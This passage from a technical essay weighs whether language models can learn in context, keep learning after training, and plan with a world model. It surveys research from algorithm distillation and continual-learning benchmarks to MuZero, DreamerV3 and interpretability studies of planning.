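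Scrambled attempts helped about as much as real ones, provided they came from a relevant task. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly imitating the attempts they were shown. Seeing an attempt made a model more likely to repeat it, and in one test this effect was stronger for the worst attempt than for the best, which is the opposite of what a reinforcement learner should do. None of the six models was a frontier model, and nobody had trained them specifically to learn from rewards in context. The result is good evidence about what such models do by default, but weaker evidence about what training could achieve.

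### Whether the student outdoes its teacher

Researchers have also trained transformers for this purpose. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment close to the one Byrnes imagines. The researchers ran ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms on thousands of tasks and saved each learner's whole history, from its first attempts to expert play. They then trained a transformer to predict the learner's next action from the history so far. Because the learners improve over time, the transformer must act slightly better than the learner in its context to predict accurately.

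One of the test environments, Dark Room, is a nine-by-nine grid with a hidden goal. The agent sees its own coordinates and gets a reward when it is on the goal. After 20 moves it returns to the centre and tries again with the goal in the same place. With its weights frozen, the transformer improved from one attempt to the next on goals that were not in its training data, and it needed less experience than the algorithm it had copied. Transformers trained only on expert play mostly failed to improve.

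*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* offers a simpler explanation. The tasks differ only in where the goal is, so the transformer could succeed by going back to wherever an earlier attempt ended with a reward, and wandering if none did. This also explains why expert training failed. Every expert attempt ends in reward, so a transformer trained only on those attempts cannot learn what to do after a failure.

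In another of Laskin and colleagues' tests, the agent chose among ten slot-machine arms. The odd-numbered arms usually paid out in training, and the even-numbered ones did in the test. The transformer adapted nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied, which is harder to explain by memorised locations. But "try the arms and stay with one that pays" is also a short rule, so the test doesn't show the open-ended learning that Byrnes has in mind.

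Byrnes complains that research in this area fails to distinguish learning things from a teacher from learning how to learn. If someone watches a friend take an hour to beat a video-game boss, then beats it in five minutes with the same trick, they have learned about the boss rather than how to learn. He proposes training the student only on recordings made while the teacher was still mediocre, then checking whether the student goes on to discover better strategies, as the teacher would have.

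Laskin and colleagues couldn't have seen this, because they trained each teacher until it was optimal, and the teachers finished slightly ahead of the student. In *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) moved to harder tasks with simulated robots and used the teacher's final performance as the ceiling. Their student came close to it on the easiest task, a two-jointed arm reaching for an unseen target, and fell short on the other three. When a reader cited this work, Byrnes replied that the student hadn't done better than its teacher on any of the four tasks.

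The clearest case of a student outperforming its training data comes from Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*. They made artificial learning histories by taking a competent policy and mixing in random moves, many at first and fewer later. In one set of experiments they never removed all the randomness, so even the best play in the data was only 40% or 50% as good as optimal play. The student scored 14.08 in Dark Room, where the best policy in the data scored 6.36, and it scored about 75% more than the best policy in the data in two other environments.

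This isn't yet what Byrnes asked for, because the student may have beaten its teacher largely by filtering out mistakes from a good strategy that was already in the data. In Dark Room, the policy under the noise was an oracle that was given the goal's location and went straight there. Suppose such a teacher chooses at random among the five possible actions half the time. It still takes the right action 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, so a student that always picks the most likely action will be right every time. Unlike the oracle, though, the student did have to find the goals for itself.

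Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, say outright that plain imitation of mediocre play gives mediocre results. Their remedy is to train a second transformer to estimate the advantage A of each recorded action, meaning how much better it was than the player's average. They then multiply the action's importance in training by

exp(A / η)

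where a smaller η favours good actions more strongly. With η = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 counts about seven times as much as one with an advantage of −1. The student can then improve on its data, but reward has entered the training, so this is no longer pure imitation. The result fits Byrnes's first claim and leaves his claim about meta-learning open.

That second claim faces a more direct challenge from work that trains a network by reward on many tasks and then freezes it. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that such a network has no algorithm to copy and has to discover its own. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that when a frozen network keeps improving on a task drastically different from its training tasks, memory can't be the reason, and the only plausible explanation is some kind of reinforcement learning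 within the forward pass. The strength of this argument depends on how different the tasks really are, which is also the main problem with Dark Room. Even a real learning process might stop after a short time, whereas Byrnes's claim is about learning that continues for millions of steps.

In these experiments, students learned faster than their teachers and made fewer mistakes than noisy teachers. None of the experiments shows a student that learned by imitation, kept learning after its teacher stopped, and found strategies the teacher had never used. This is limited evidence for Byrnes, because most of the experiments used small networks and simple tasks, and few would have revealed such a student even if one had existed.

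### Recurrent designs

The depth argument applies to standard transformers, but engineers can build other kinds of networks. A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates with every token and carries forward without turning it into words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the longest possible unbroken chain of computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than to the logarithm of that length. A network could also feed its last layer's activations back into its first layer, which would carry thousands of numbers each time rather than 17 bits.

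Some existing models may already have moved in this direction. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that produces text through repeated rounds of refinement. The model's unbroken chain of computation can be up to 28.6 times as long as that of the comparable Gemma 4 model if people can't interpret what passes between the rounds, but only 1.1 times as long if they can.

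Recurrence alone doesn't guarantee extra depth, however. Mamba, the design that Beaussant and Mounsif used, updates its state by a linear rule. In its basic form this is

hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ

where xₜ is the new input and A and B are matrices. Starting from an empty state, three steps give

h₃ = A²Bx₁ + ABx₂ + Bx₃

Within a single layer, Mamba's updates amount to a plain sum, which a computer can calculate by combining terms in pairs instead of working through them one at a time. The calculation therefore needs far fewer dependent steps than there are updates. Updates that pass the state through a non-linear function at every step generally can't be computed this way, so they do provide the long chain of dependent steps that Byrnes says learning requires.

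A reader challenged Byrnes with the case of a recurrent network whose hidden state is as large as another network's full set of weights. Byrnes agreed that in principle a billion numbers in the hidden state could act as a billion weights, with each recurrent step imitating a weight update. He strongly believes that this won't happen in any useful system, because training wouldn't find the right update rule and running the network would take many orders of magnitude too much computation. The serial limit on transformers doesn't apply to a recurrent network, so his conclusion rests entirely on his judgement about training and computation.

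This case also makes "fixed weights" a poor description of what is missing. Another reader suggested that in a network of this kind, the fixed weights would only have to encode a rule for learning, while the changing state came to hold the understanding. A deep Q network also has a fixed part, because its weights change but the code that updates them doesn't. So does the brain in Byrnes's account, since he thinks the genome supplies the cortex's learning algorithm. A lifelong learner needs a large store that it can keep rewriting and a good rule for rewriting it, whether engineers call that store "weights" or "state".

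Small systems along these lines exist. One reader trained a recurrent network to imitate a slot-machine algorithm over 50 steps and found that it kept learning successfully up to step 100. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes a more ambitious attempt, in which researchers trained networks with "fast weights", which change as the network reads, to learn a series of image-recognition tasks. After comparing their method with others built on large pretrained models, they concluded that it needed further scaling up.

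Byrnes sees little reason to train one network to imitate another as it learns. If engineers know of a good learning algorithm, it is simpler to write it as code and run it directly, and he expects somebody will eventually do so. He would count a language model as a continual learner if its surrounding code kept updating its weights from new experience, but he doubts that these updates would produce useful new concepts.

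## Experiments on language models that keep learning after training

Researchers have built language models whose weights keep changing as new material arrives. Whether lifelong learning separates brain-like AGI from language-model-based AGI depends on how well these models work, especially whether they can build on what they learn or only recall it.

The methods differ in where the new material ends up. The simplest keep it as text. After each task the model writes notes or a summary, and the software puts them into the context window next time. Once the notes no longer fit, the software stores them and retrieves only the ones that look relevant. Other methods change weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while the original weights stay fixed. The most common type, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one:

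W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, it holds 16 million numbers. An adapter made of a 4,000 × 8 matrix B and an 8 × 4,000 matrix A holds 64,000, or 0.4% as many. Developers can also keep training the main weights.

### Why new learning destroys old learning

When developers train a network on one task and then on another, its performance on the first often collapses. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. It happens because the tasks share weights and the loss on the new task contains no information about the old one.

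For example, a tiny network might compute y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A requires the answer 2 for the input (1, 1), and training on it sets both weights to 1. Task B then requires the answer 3 for the input (1, 0). Only w₁ affects that answer, so training raises w₁ to 3, and the network now answers 4 on task A. Weights of 3 and −1 would have been right for both tasks, but task B's data contains no information about w₂.

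To limit forgetting, developers can mix old examples into the new training data, penalise large changes to the network's weights, or train an adapter on the new material. Penalising changes may also make it harder for the network to learn.

### Why a model's own output is not enough

A deployed model produces an enormous amount of text, and it would be convenient if training on that text made the model better. Without a filter, it doesn't. Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia 70% of the time and Sydney 30% of the time. In a large sample of its answers, 70% will be "Canberra". The probabilities that minimise the loss on this sample are 0.7 and 0.3, which the model already has. In general, the average update is zero:

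Σ p(y) ∇ln p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0

Here the sum is over every text y the model could produce, and ∇ gives the direction in which the optimiser would move the weights. In practice, training can make the model worse because samples are finite. An answer with a probability of 1% will be missing from a sample of 100 about 37% of the time, and training on that sample then makes the answer even rarer. Over many rounds, the model's output becomes less varied.

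The update is no longer zero when something other than the model's existing tendencies shapes the training data. For example, a check that removes the wrong answer "Sydney" leaves only correct answers in the sample. New documents, a stronger model or a reward can also supply information that the weights lack.

Extra computation can help too. A model could reason for 10,000 tokens and then train to give its conclusion immediately. The model would generate all the training text itself, but the conclusion may be better than its immediate answer would have been. This matters for Byrnes's argument about fixed weights, because such training would store the result of a long chain of steps in the weights, where a single forward pass can use it.

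### Forgetting in notes and in weights

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B. In one test, the model trained in turn on using software tools, answering questions about company finances and answering biology questions, with 500 examples of each. A method called GEPA, which leaves the weights alone and keeps rewriting the model's instructions, raised the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of the gain during the biology stage. Forgetting can therefore occur even when the weights don't change, because an edit to the instructions that suits a new task can undo what suited the old one.

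Self-distillation was steadier, and was the only method to finish all three tasks at or above its starting level. It trains the weights on a new task while pulling the model's answers towards those it gave before. But the same pull did harm when facts changed. The researchers trained the model on facts that had changed between successive snapshots of Wikipedia, and tested it on unchanged facts as well. On a scale from 0 to 1, self-distillation's score for the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA did best on the changed facts, though it reached only 0.24, and its score for unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Reinforcement learning with GRPO gained less on the changed facts, 1.6 points on average, but largely avoided the trade-off between learning changed facts and retaining unchanged ones.

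The researchers also tested whether experience helps an agent complete chains of Gmail tasks in which each step depends on the last, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A playbook of notes raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training the 8-billion-weight model on a stronger agent's successful runs raised its success from zero to 40%, but its success on ten-step chains was only 6.7%.

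These results come from small models, and the 8-billion-weight model ran with its reasoning mode off, so the ranking may be different for frontier models. The trade-offs are more likely to last, because a learner has to determine which old beliefs to change when it learns a new fact, wherever it stores those beliefs.

### Turning a document into weights

A more direct way to learn from a text is context distillation. The same model acts as teacher and student, but only the teacher has the document in its context window. The software generates questions about the document, the teacher answers them, and training moves the student's answers towards the teacher's. If c is the document, x a question and y an answer, training minimises the average difference between two sets of probabilities:

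KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ p′(y | x) )

The left-hand probabilities come from the original model when it is given the document, and the right-hand ones come from the changed model without it. The KL divergence measures the difference between them and is zero when they agree. This method avoids the problem of training on raw output because the new information comes from the document.

Training an adapter for each document is slow. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network to read a document and produce the adapter directly. This takes less than a second, compared with 40 seconds to several minutes for ordinary context distillation. On a standard reading test, a 2-billion-weight model with the adapter achieved about 82% of the score it got when given the passage. The model could read only about 8,000 tokens at once, but with the adapters it could recall a number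 hidden anywhere in a 40,000-token text.

Some of the tests required more than recall, and they suggest that the model can reason somewhat with what the adapter holds. On questions that combine facts from different parts of a long text, the model kept about 86% of the score it got with the text in its context. It kept about 91% on questions that apply background knowledge to a situation, but only about 66% on questions that require counting or arithmetic over a passage.

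However, the student learns to match what the teacher understood from the document. If Byrnes is right that a model without linear algebra can't make sense of a textbook, then distilling its reading of the book would put the same confusion into its weights. The model would have to absorb chapter one, use its changed weights to understand chapter two, then absorb that, and so on. Charakorn and colleagues found a small effect in this direction on two sets of long documents, where a model that had absorbed a text did slightly better when it also read the text again. They suggest that the adapter supplied information from passages the model had overlooked or the software had cut off, which is much less than using an earlier idea to understand a new one.

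*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduces SEAL, in which the model writes its own training material. Given a passage, it writes implications and restatements, then trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards writing that leads to better answers afterwards. When answering questions without the passage, the model scored 47% with SEAL, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. The model was learning how to study, which is closer to what Byrnes wants than storing facts. But as updates accumulated, performance on earlier tasks declined gradually without collapsing. *STABLE* (2025) attributes the decline to unchecked updates, and adds a gate that rejects or shrinks those that cause too much forgetting.

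Good scores on questions about a passage can overstate how well a model has learned it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces ImprintBench, a benchmark built from news events, changes to programming libraries and people's changing personal histories. It tests whether a system can take in new information, replace outdated beliefs, work out indirect references, combine new facts with old knowledge, bring up a fact without being asked for it directly, and recognise what it doesn't know. Both retrieval and further training failed in systematic ways.

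### Notes against weights on unfamiliar puzzles

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) provides the clearest comparison so far between learning in notes and learning in weights. It uses ARC puzzles, in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another, because they require almost no knowledge of the world. A system worked through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule appeared eight times, sometimes after a long gap and always with a new grid, so remembering an earlier answer didn't help.

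The system could ask for up to eight worked examples of a rule and make up to eight wrong attempts, with a penalty of one point for each. Failing a puzzle brought the full 16-point penalty. Afterwards the researchers froze the system and gave it new grids for the 25 old rules, then 100 puzzles with rules it had not seen before. They measured how much lower its total penalty was than that of an identical system whose memory they had wiped before every puzzle.

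| System | Saving on old rules | Saving on new rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B, own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, stored examples only | 37% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained adapter | 57% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, notes with expert guidance | 74% | 7% |

The negative figures and the 7% are within the range of chance. With its ordinary notes, the smaller model did worse on old rules than a simple program that replayed examples it had already obtained. This was partly due to the software. GLM-5.3 Flash wrote down a rule for every puzzle, but its memory system showed it only six entries at a time and selected them before it received the puzzle. The right rule reached the model on only 40 of 154 occasions. When instructed to write a program for each rule, test it, store it and reuse it, the system saved 74%. With the same guidance, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna saved between 62% and 72% in three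 software packages.

So notes can work well for remembering, but they didn't measurably help with new rules, even though the old and new rules share building blocks. The software that generated the grids expresses all the old rules with one library of 160 basic operations, and a good note-taker could have recorded the ones that recurred. In one run, the larger model, which had solved 98% of the puzzles itself, wrote all the notes and programs. The smaller model still got no benefit from them on new rules.

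The adapter did help, raising the smaller model's score from 18 to between 47 and 52 of the 100 new puzzles. During training, the smaller model played, the larger model showed what it would have done in each situation, and the software updated the adapter between rounds. Part of the gain came from learning to use the software, since the untrained model solved 31 puzzles without it. The trained model still solved at least 16 more than that, so it had also become better at the puzzles themselves. With two users, each with 25 rules of their own, the saving on new rules rose to 40%, and with four users it was 39%.

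This is good evidence for Byrnes's view that some learning needs to go into the weights. It also supports his doubts about imitation, because the student depended on a stronger teacher that already knew how to solve the puzzles. Lenton and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and self-distillation without such a teacher, but both failed. Most of their runs used fairly small models on the easiest of three sets of puzzles, so frontier models may be better at using notes or at learning without a teacher.

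### Models that know nothing after a certain date

None of these studies removed linear algebra from a model's training data and then gave the model a textbook on it. The nearest substitute is a model trained only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (2026), by Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, so it should never have seen a computer program. The researchers showed models of this kind a few Python functions and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem.

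The models' few correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the function that decodes it. Talkie only had to change a plus sign to a minus sign, but picking the right sign to change suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation. Larger models did better, though the improvement was slow.

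This fits Byrnes's prediction, but it is a weaker test than the one he proposed, because it involved a handful of functions rather than a textbook and because talkie is far less capable than a frontier model. Errors in scanned text also limit vintage models. In one comparison, a model trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Levine and colleagues estimate that enough old text exists to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, so experiments on vintage models alone may never show what a frontier model could do.

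Other researchers have set models the harder task of inventing a later idea without a textbook. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis suggested training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarises a *Nature* report on early attempts. Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of experimental results that physicists of the time couldn't explain. To explain the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of the period.

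A success would also need checking, because modern text leaks into old collections through wrong dates and introductions added later. Such leaks exposed Talkie to Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for leaks by measuring the probability a model assigns to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. For several models trained on old text, the descriptions start to become less probable around the cut-off date, as they should, but an average can't rule out a leak of the one idea a particular test depends on.

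Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that no amount of scaling will fix this. In Zahavy's view, language models can generalise from many examples and deduce conclusions from premises, but are "structurally incapable" of proposing new premises when data are scarce, as Einstein did. The failures of small vintage models don't establish a claim that strong. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to 张, the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers this real conceptual progress because the AI introduced small new abstractions, although it combined them with ideas already in the literature. A model can therefore invent a new concept and use it within a single piece of work. Neither the proof nor the vintage models settle Byrnes's claim, which is about large sets of concepts that depend on one another.

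### What the learner is

Deployed assistants retain information between conversations mainly through notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, describes how Claude and ChatGPT write short memories that the software adds to later conversations, and how programmers keep a file of standing instructions for every new coding agent. A single running copy of the model learns nothing that outlasts its context window, but the model and its notes, taken together, keep changing for as long as people use them.

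The essay goes further and argues that notes plus new models can replace continual updating for most practical purposes. Suppose a model has a context window of a million tokens, needs half of it for the task at hand, and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each of ten tasks a day. The memories fill the remaining space in

500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

By then or soon after, the company releases a better model, which inherits the notes and compresses them. A reader pointed out that any documentation people have published on the web may also enter the new model's pretraining data. The essay argues that if the interval between models shrank from 50 days to a day or an hour, the series of models would be hard to distinguish from one continually learning system.

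In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, described retraining its autocomplete model on users' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions, with a new version every few hours. Each version has fixed weights, but successive versions learn from use. The task is narrow, though, and the company's engineers built and ran the retraining process.

The essay's argument depends on notes passing on what matters, but they mostly failed to do so on unfamiliar puzzles. The argument is more convincing for learning facts about an employer than for learning a new field of study, where the learner has to change how it thinks. Successive models would have to pass on discoveries through the weights to learn a new field.

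### Whether errors would compound

Byrnes objects that errors would compound if each model trained on its predecessors' work, because mistaken ideas would enter the next model's training data along with good ones, and later work would build on them. There are signs of this on a small scale. Lenton and colleagues cite a study in which a model kept rewriting a memory that helped it at first but later made it worse. Quirks can also spread between models. After training with a modern AI as its judge, an early version of talkie wrote in numbered lists of tips, a style out of place in 1930.

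The usual reply is that checked results differ from raw output. Suppose each step in a line of research is right 95% of the time and depends on the step before. After 20 steps the whole line is right with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Suppose a check passes every correct step and catches 99% of the wrong ones, and the model tries again after each rejection. Then only about 0.05% of the steps that pass are wrong, and the probability that all 20 are right rises to about 99%. Computer proof checkers and good software tests can come close to this accuracy.

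Learning from rewards depends on how reliably the reward checks the model's answers. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, GRPO worked fairly well when it rewarded the model for giving the correct new fact. It made the model worse when it rewarded correct guesses about whether a company's shares would rise or fall after an annual report. Share prices depend on much besides the report, so sound readings often went unrewarded and bad ones were often rewarded. The two tasks differ in other ways too, but one would expect such a noisy reward to introduce errors. Much of what people learn over a career, such as which problems are worth years of work, gets similarly noisy feedback and can't be checked like a proof. People face this difficulty too, so a brain-like AGI would not escape it just by continually updating its weights.

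### Which systems qualify

Online lifelong learning requires lasting changes to the learner and no separate training phase. The verdict depends on where one draws the learner's boundary:

| System | What changes | Online lifelong learning? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One running copy | Only the context | No |
| Model with notes or retrieval | Stored text | Only if the notes are part of the learner |
| Doc-to-LoRA | An adapter for each document | Not as tested, because lessons don't accumulate |
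| SEAL | Weights, after each new passage or task | Partly, but old learning fades |
| Adapter in Continual-ARC | Added weights, between rounds of play | Yes, for 200 rounds and with a teacher |
| Succession of models | Main weights, at each new version | Only if the whole series is the learner and new versions come often |

A language model that stores up experience and absorbs it every few minutes should count as learning continually if people do. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes the human hippocampus as holding recent experience for hours to weeks, while long-term memory changes slowly over days. A strict reader could still call an update between rounds a separate training phase, but that standard might exclude people too.

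On this evidence, engineers can add online lifelong learning to a language model, and the result is still a language model. They haven't yet added the open-ended kind that Byrnes describes, in which a system without a teacher keeps building new concepts on earlier ones for years. The adapter in Continual-ARC had 25 rules to learn from and a teacher that could already solve nearly all of them.

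## Whether language models trained by reinforcement learning plan with a model of the world

The third feature, model-based reinforcement learning, requires a system to plan, since a system could keep learning for years and still act purely from habit. Byrnes uses the term loosely, but two well-known programs meet even a strict definition. Comparing them with language models shows what the usual training of language models leaves out.

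### Two programs that plan with a learned model

Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind introduced MuZero in 2019. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched ahead using the rules of the game, which its programmers had supplied. MuZero searches without them and has to learn a substitute, which consists of three functions:

- h turns recent observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers: s = h(observations)
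- g predicts the reward and the next hidden state for any action: (r, s′) = g(s, a)
- f suggests promising actions and estimates the state's value: (P, V) = f(s)

Before each move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures. It starts at the current state and repeatedly follows the action with the highest score, which is roughly

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value that earlier simulations found after action a, N is the number of simulations that have passed through this state, and n(a) is the number of those that took action a. Suppose c = 1.25 and N = 16. A move with Q = 0.6, P = 0.5 and 10 tries scores 0.83. A move with Q = 0.5, P = 0.3 and 2 tries scores 1.0, so MuZero tries the less explored move next. When it reaches a state it hasn't examined, g and f supply the prediction and the value, and the program uses them to update every Q on the path.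 After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, it plays a move, favouring the moves it explored most.

MuZero's hidden state does not have to resemble a board. Training compares the model's predictions over five steps with the actual rewards, the final results and the moves the search preferred, so the model can ignore anything irrelevant to play. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it at Go. To measure how much the search contributed, DeepMind gave the trained program 50 seconds per Go move instead of a tenth of a second. This raised its rating by more than 1,000 Elo points, about the gap between a strong amateur and the best professionals.

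DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses its model at a different time. It compresses each observation into a short code and learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. Then it imagines. Starting from a stored moment of real experience, the actor picks actions and the world model predicts the results for about 15 steps, with no contact with the real game. A critic estimates the value of the imagined states, and the program combines its estimates with the imagined rewards, working backwards:

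Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)V(sₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁]

When λ = 0, the return uses only the critic's next estimate for later rewards, and when λ = 1, it uses the imagined rewards through to the end. If γ = 0.9, λ = 0.5, the immediate reward is 0, the critic's estimate is 2 and the return from the next step is 4, then Rₜ = 0.9 × (1 + 2) = 2.7. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that led to higher returns than the critic estimated. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with one set of settings and was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations.

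DreamerV3 doesn't search when it plays, but its actor was trained on sequences predicted by a world model. So a system that doesn't visibly search when it acts may still have learned with a model.

### What the language-model update contains

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the quantity to increase is the average reward over the answers y that a model might give to a prompt x. The policy gradient is the direction in which to move the weights:

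∇J = Σ p(y | x) × (r(y) − b) × Σ ∇ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The first sum runs over possible answers and the second over the tokens of one answer. The software estimates the first sum from a few sampled answers. The baseline b, such as GRPO's average reward over attempts at the same prompt, makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average.

RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture on this kind of training, gives the example of asking for the sum of all primes below 20, with a reward of 1 for the answer 77. If a single adjustable number z sets the probability p of that answer through the usual S-shaped logistic curve, the gradient works out as

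dJ/dz = p(1 − p)

At p = 0.2 this is 0.16. At p = 0.000001 it is about 0.000001. The method strengthens successes that already occur, and at that success rate the model would almost certainly never earn a reward in any practical number of attempts.

The policy-gradient formula has no term for predicting the next state or exploring actions the model didn't take, and GRPO also has no critic. DreamerV3's actor learns by a policy gradient too, so the two systems differ in what they train on rather than in the update rule. DreamerV3's actor trains on futures that its own model predicts, while the language model trains on its actual attempts.

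That difference matters less in mathematics than in most other tasks. Without tools, a language model changes only its own text, so it has nothing to learn about how the world responds, and writing a line of reasoning is the same as trying it out. A world model becomes useful when a program, a website or a person responds to what the model writes.

| | Learned model of consequences | Where it tries out futures | What picks the action |
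| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuZero | Separate network | In a search tree, before each move | The search |
| DreamerV3 | Separate network | In imagined sequences, during training | The actor |
| Language model with verifiable rewards | None separate | In real attempts and written reasoning | Probabilities for the next token |

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict what programs and people will do next, since it has read countless records of both. In MuZero, one network predicts what will follow a move and another estimates how good that is, but a language model uses the same output both to predict text and to choose what to do. Its next-token probabilities start as a forecast of human text, and reinforcement learning then shifts them towards whatever earns reward, so they are no longer a neutral forecast of anything. If such a model compares possible futures, it has to do so in its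 hidden layers or in the text it writes.

### Board states and street maps

Researchers have looked for world models in those hidden layers. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict moves in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The training data listed the squares played in each game but didn't include the board or the rules. The network's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers then retrained it without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. When tested on games with that opening, its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it had learned something more general than a list of games.

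Next, they trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the colour of each disc from the transformer's activations. It misread 1.7% of the squares, compared with 26% for a probe of an untrained network. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also altered the activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The transformer's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, with an average of 0.06 errors per position, compared with 2.59 without the change to the activations.

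The network thus uses its internal representation of the board to pick moves, so it has the world model that model-based reinforcement learning requires. It lacks the other requirement, planning, because it learned from random games and has no goal to plan toward.

A transformer can predict well even when its model of the world is incomplete. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in New York. The transformers almost always proposed a legal next turn, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from one model's behaviour contained impossible streets. When they closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. In 2025, Vafa's group trained a transformer that predicted the orbits of planets well. When they fine-tuned it to predict the forces between the bodies, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. A patchwork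 of rules can produce good predictions in familiar conditions, but a planner needs a model that still works after the planner takes an unusual action.

### What would count as planning

A system plans if it represents a possible outcome before acting, that representation depends on the action it is considering, and it chooses the action because of how good the outcome would be. Changing the represented outcome should therefore change the earlier actions in a way that suits the new outcome.

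A system can appear to plan without meeting this standard. A chess player can reach a good position by playing a memorised opening, without thinking about that position at all. A language model can also contain information about later words by accident. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine distinguish "pre-caching", in which a network computes something now because it will be useful later, from "breadcrumbs", in which computation that helps with the next token happens to help with later ones too. They found mostly breadcrumbs in a small GPT-2 model trained on ordinary text, with some sign of more pre-caching in larger models.

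The best-known evidence that a language model plans ahead comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which includes a study of rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model a line ending in "grab it" and asked for the next line of the couplet. Before the model wrote the first word of that line, features (patterns of activation with an identifiable meaning) for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the end of the first line, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a "green" feature instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green". Across 25 poems, swaps of this kind produced the intended final word about 70% of the time.

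The evidence is causal, because the researchers changed only the goal and the model adjusted the words leading up to it. But the plan spans only about ten words, and the study found such features in only about half the poems it examined. The evidence that the model has a target and a route to it is also clearer than any evidence that it compares outcomes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), by Jatin Nainani and colleagues, found that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, wrote the same couplets by improvising. On coding problems it switched between planning and improvising, even within a single answer. Instruction tuning refined planning that the pretrained model already did.

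Game-playing networks allow cleaner tests of planning. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero with its search switched off. In positions with a clear best line of play, a simple probe of the network's activations could predict the move Leela would make on the turn after its current one with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the activations on that later move's square made the network much worse at choosing the current move. The network had learned from games in which Leela did search, so training a network to reproduce the results of planning can evidently give it some ability to look ahead.

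Work on the puzzle game Sokoban suggests that planning may not need a separate world model. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network to play it with ordinary model-free reinforcement learning. The network did better when they let it run for a few extra steps before its first move, as a planner would.

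In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues found the plan in the network's activations. For each square of the puzzle, they could read whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Over successive steps, the network extended its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and dropped routes that didn't work. When the researchers wrote a different route into the activations, the agent often followed it. This meets the standard for planning, although the system had no dynamics network, no search code and no training objective for learning a model.

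So a network can learn to plan without parts built explicitly for planning. This doesn't show that language models have learned to do the same, because the Sokoban network is recurrent and was trained only on one game, in which looking ahead constantly helps. The evidence from inside language models shows planning only over short spans, and their longer plans are written in the chain of thought.

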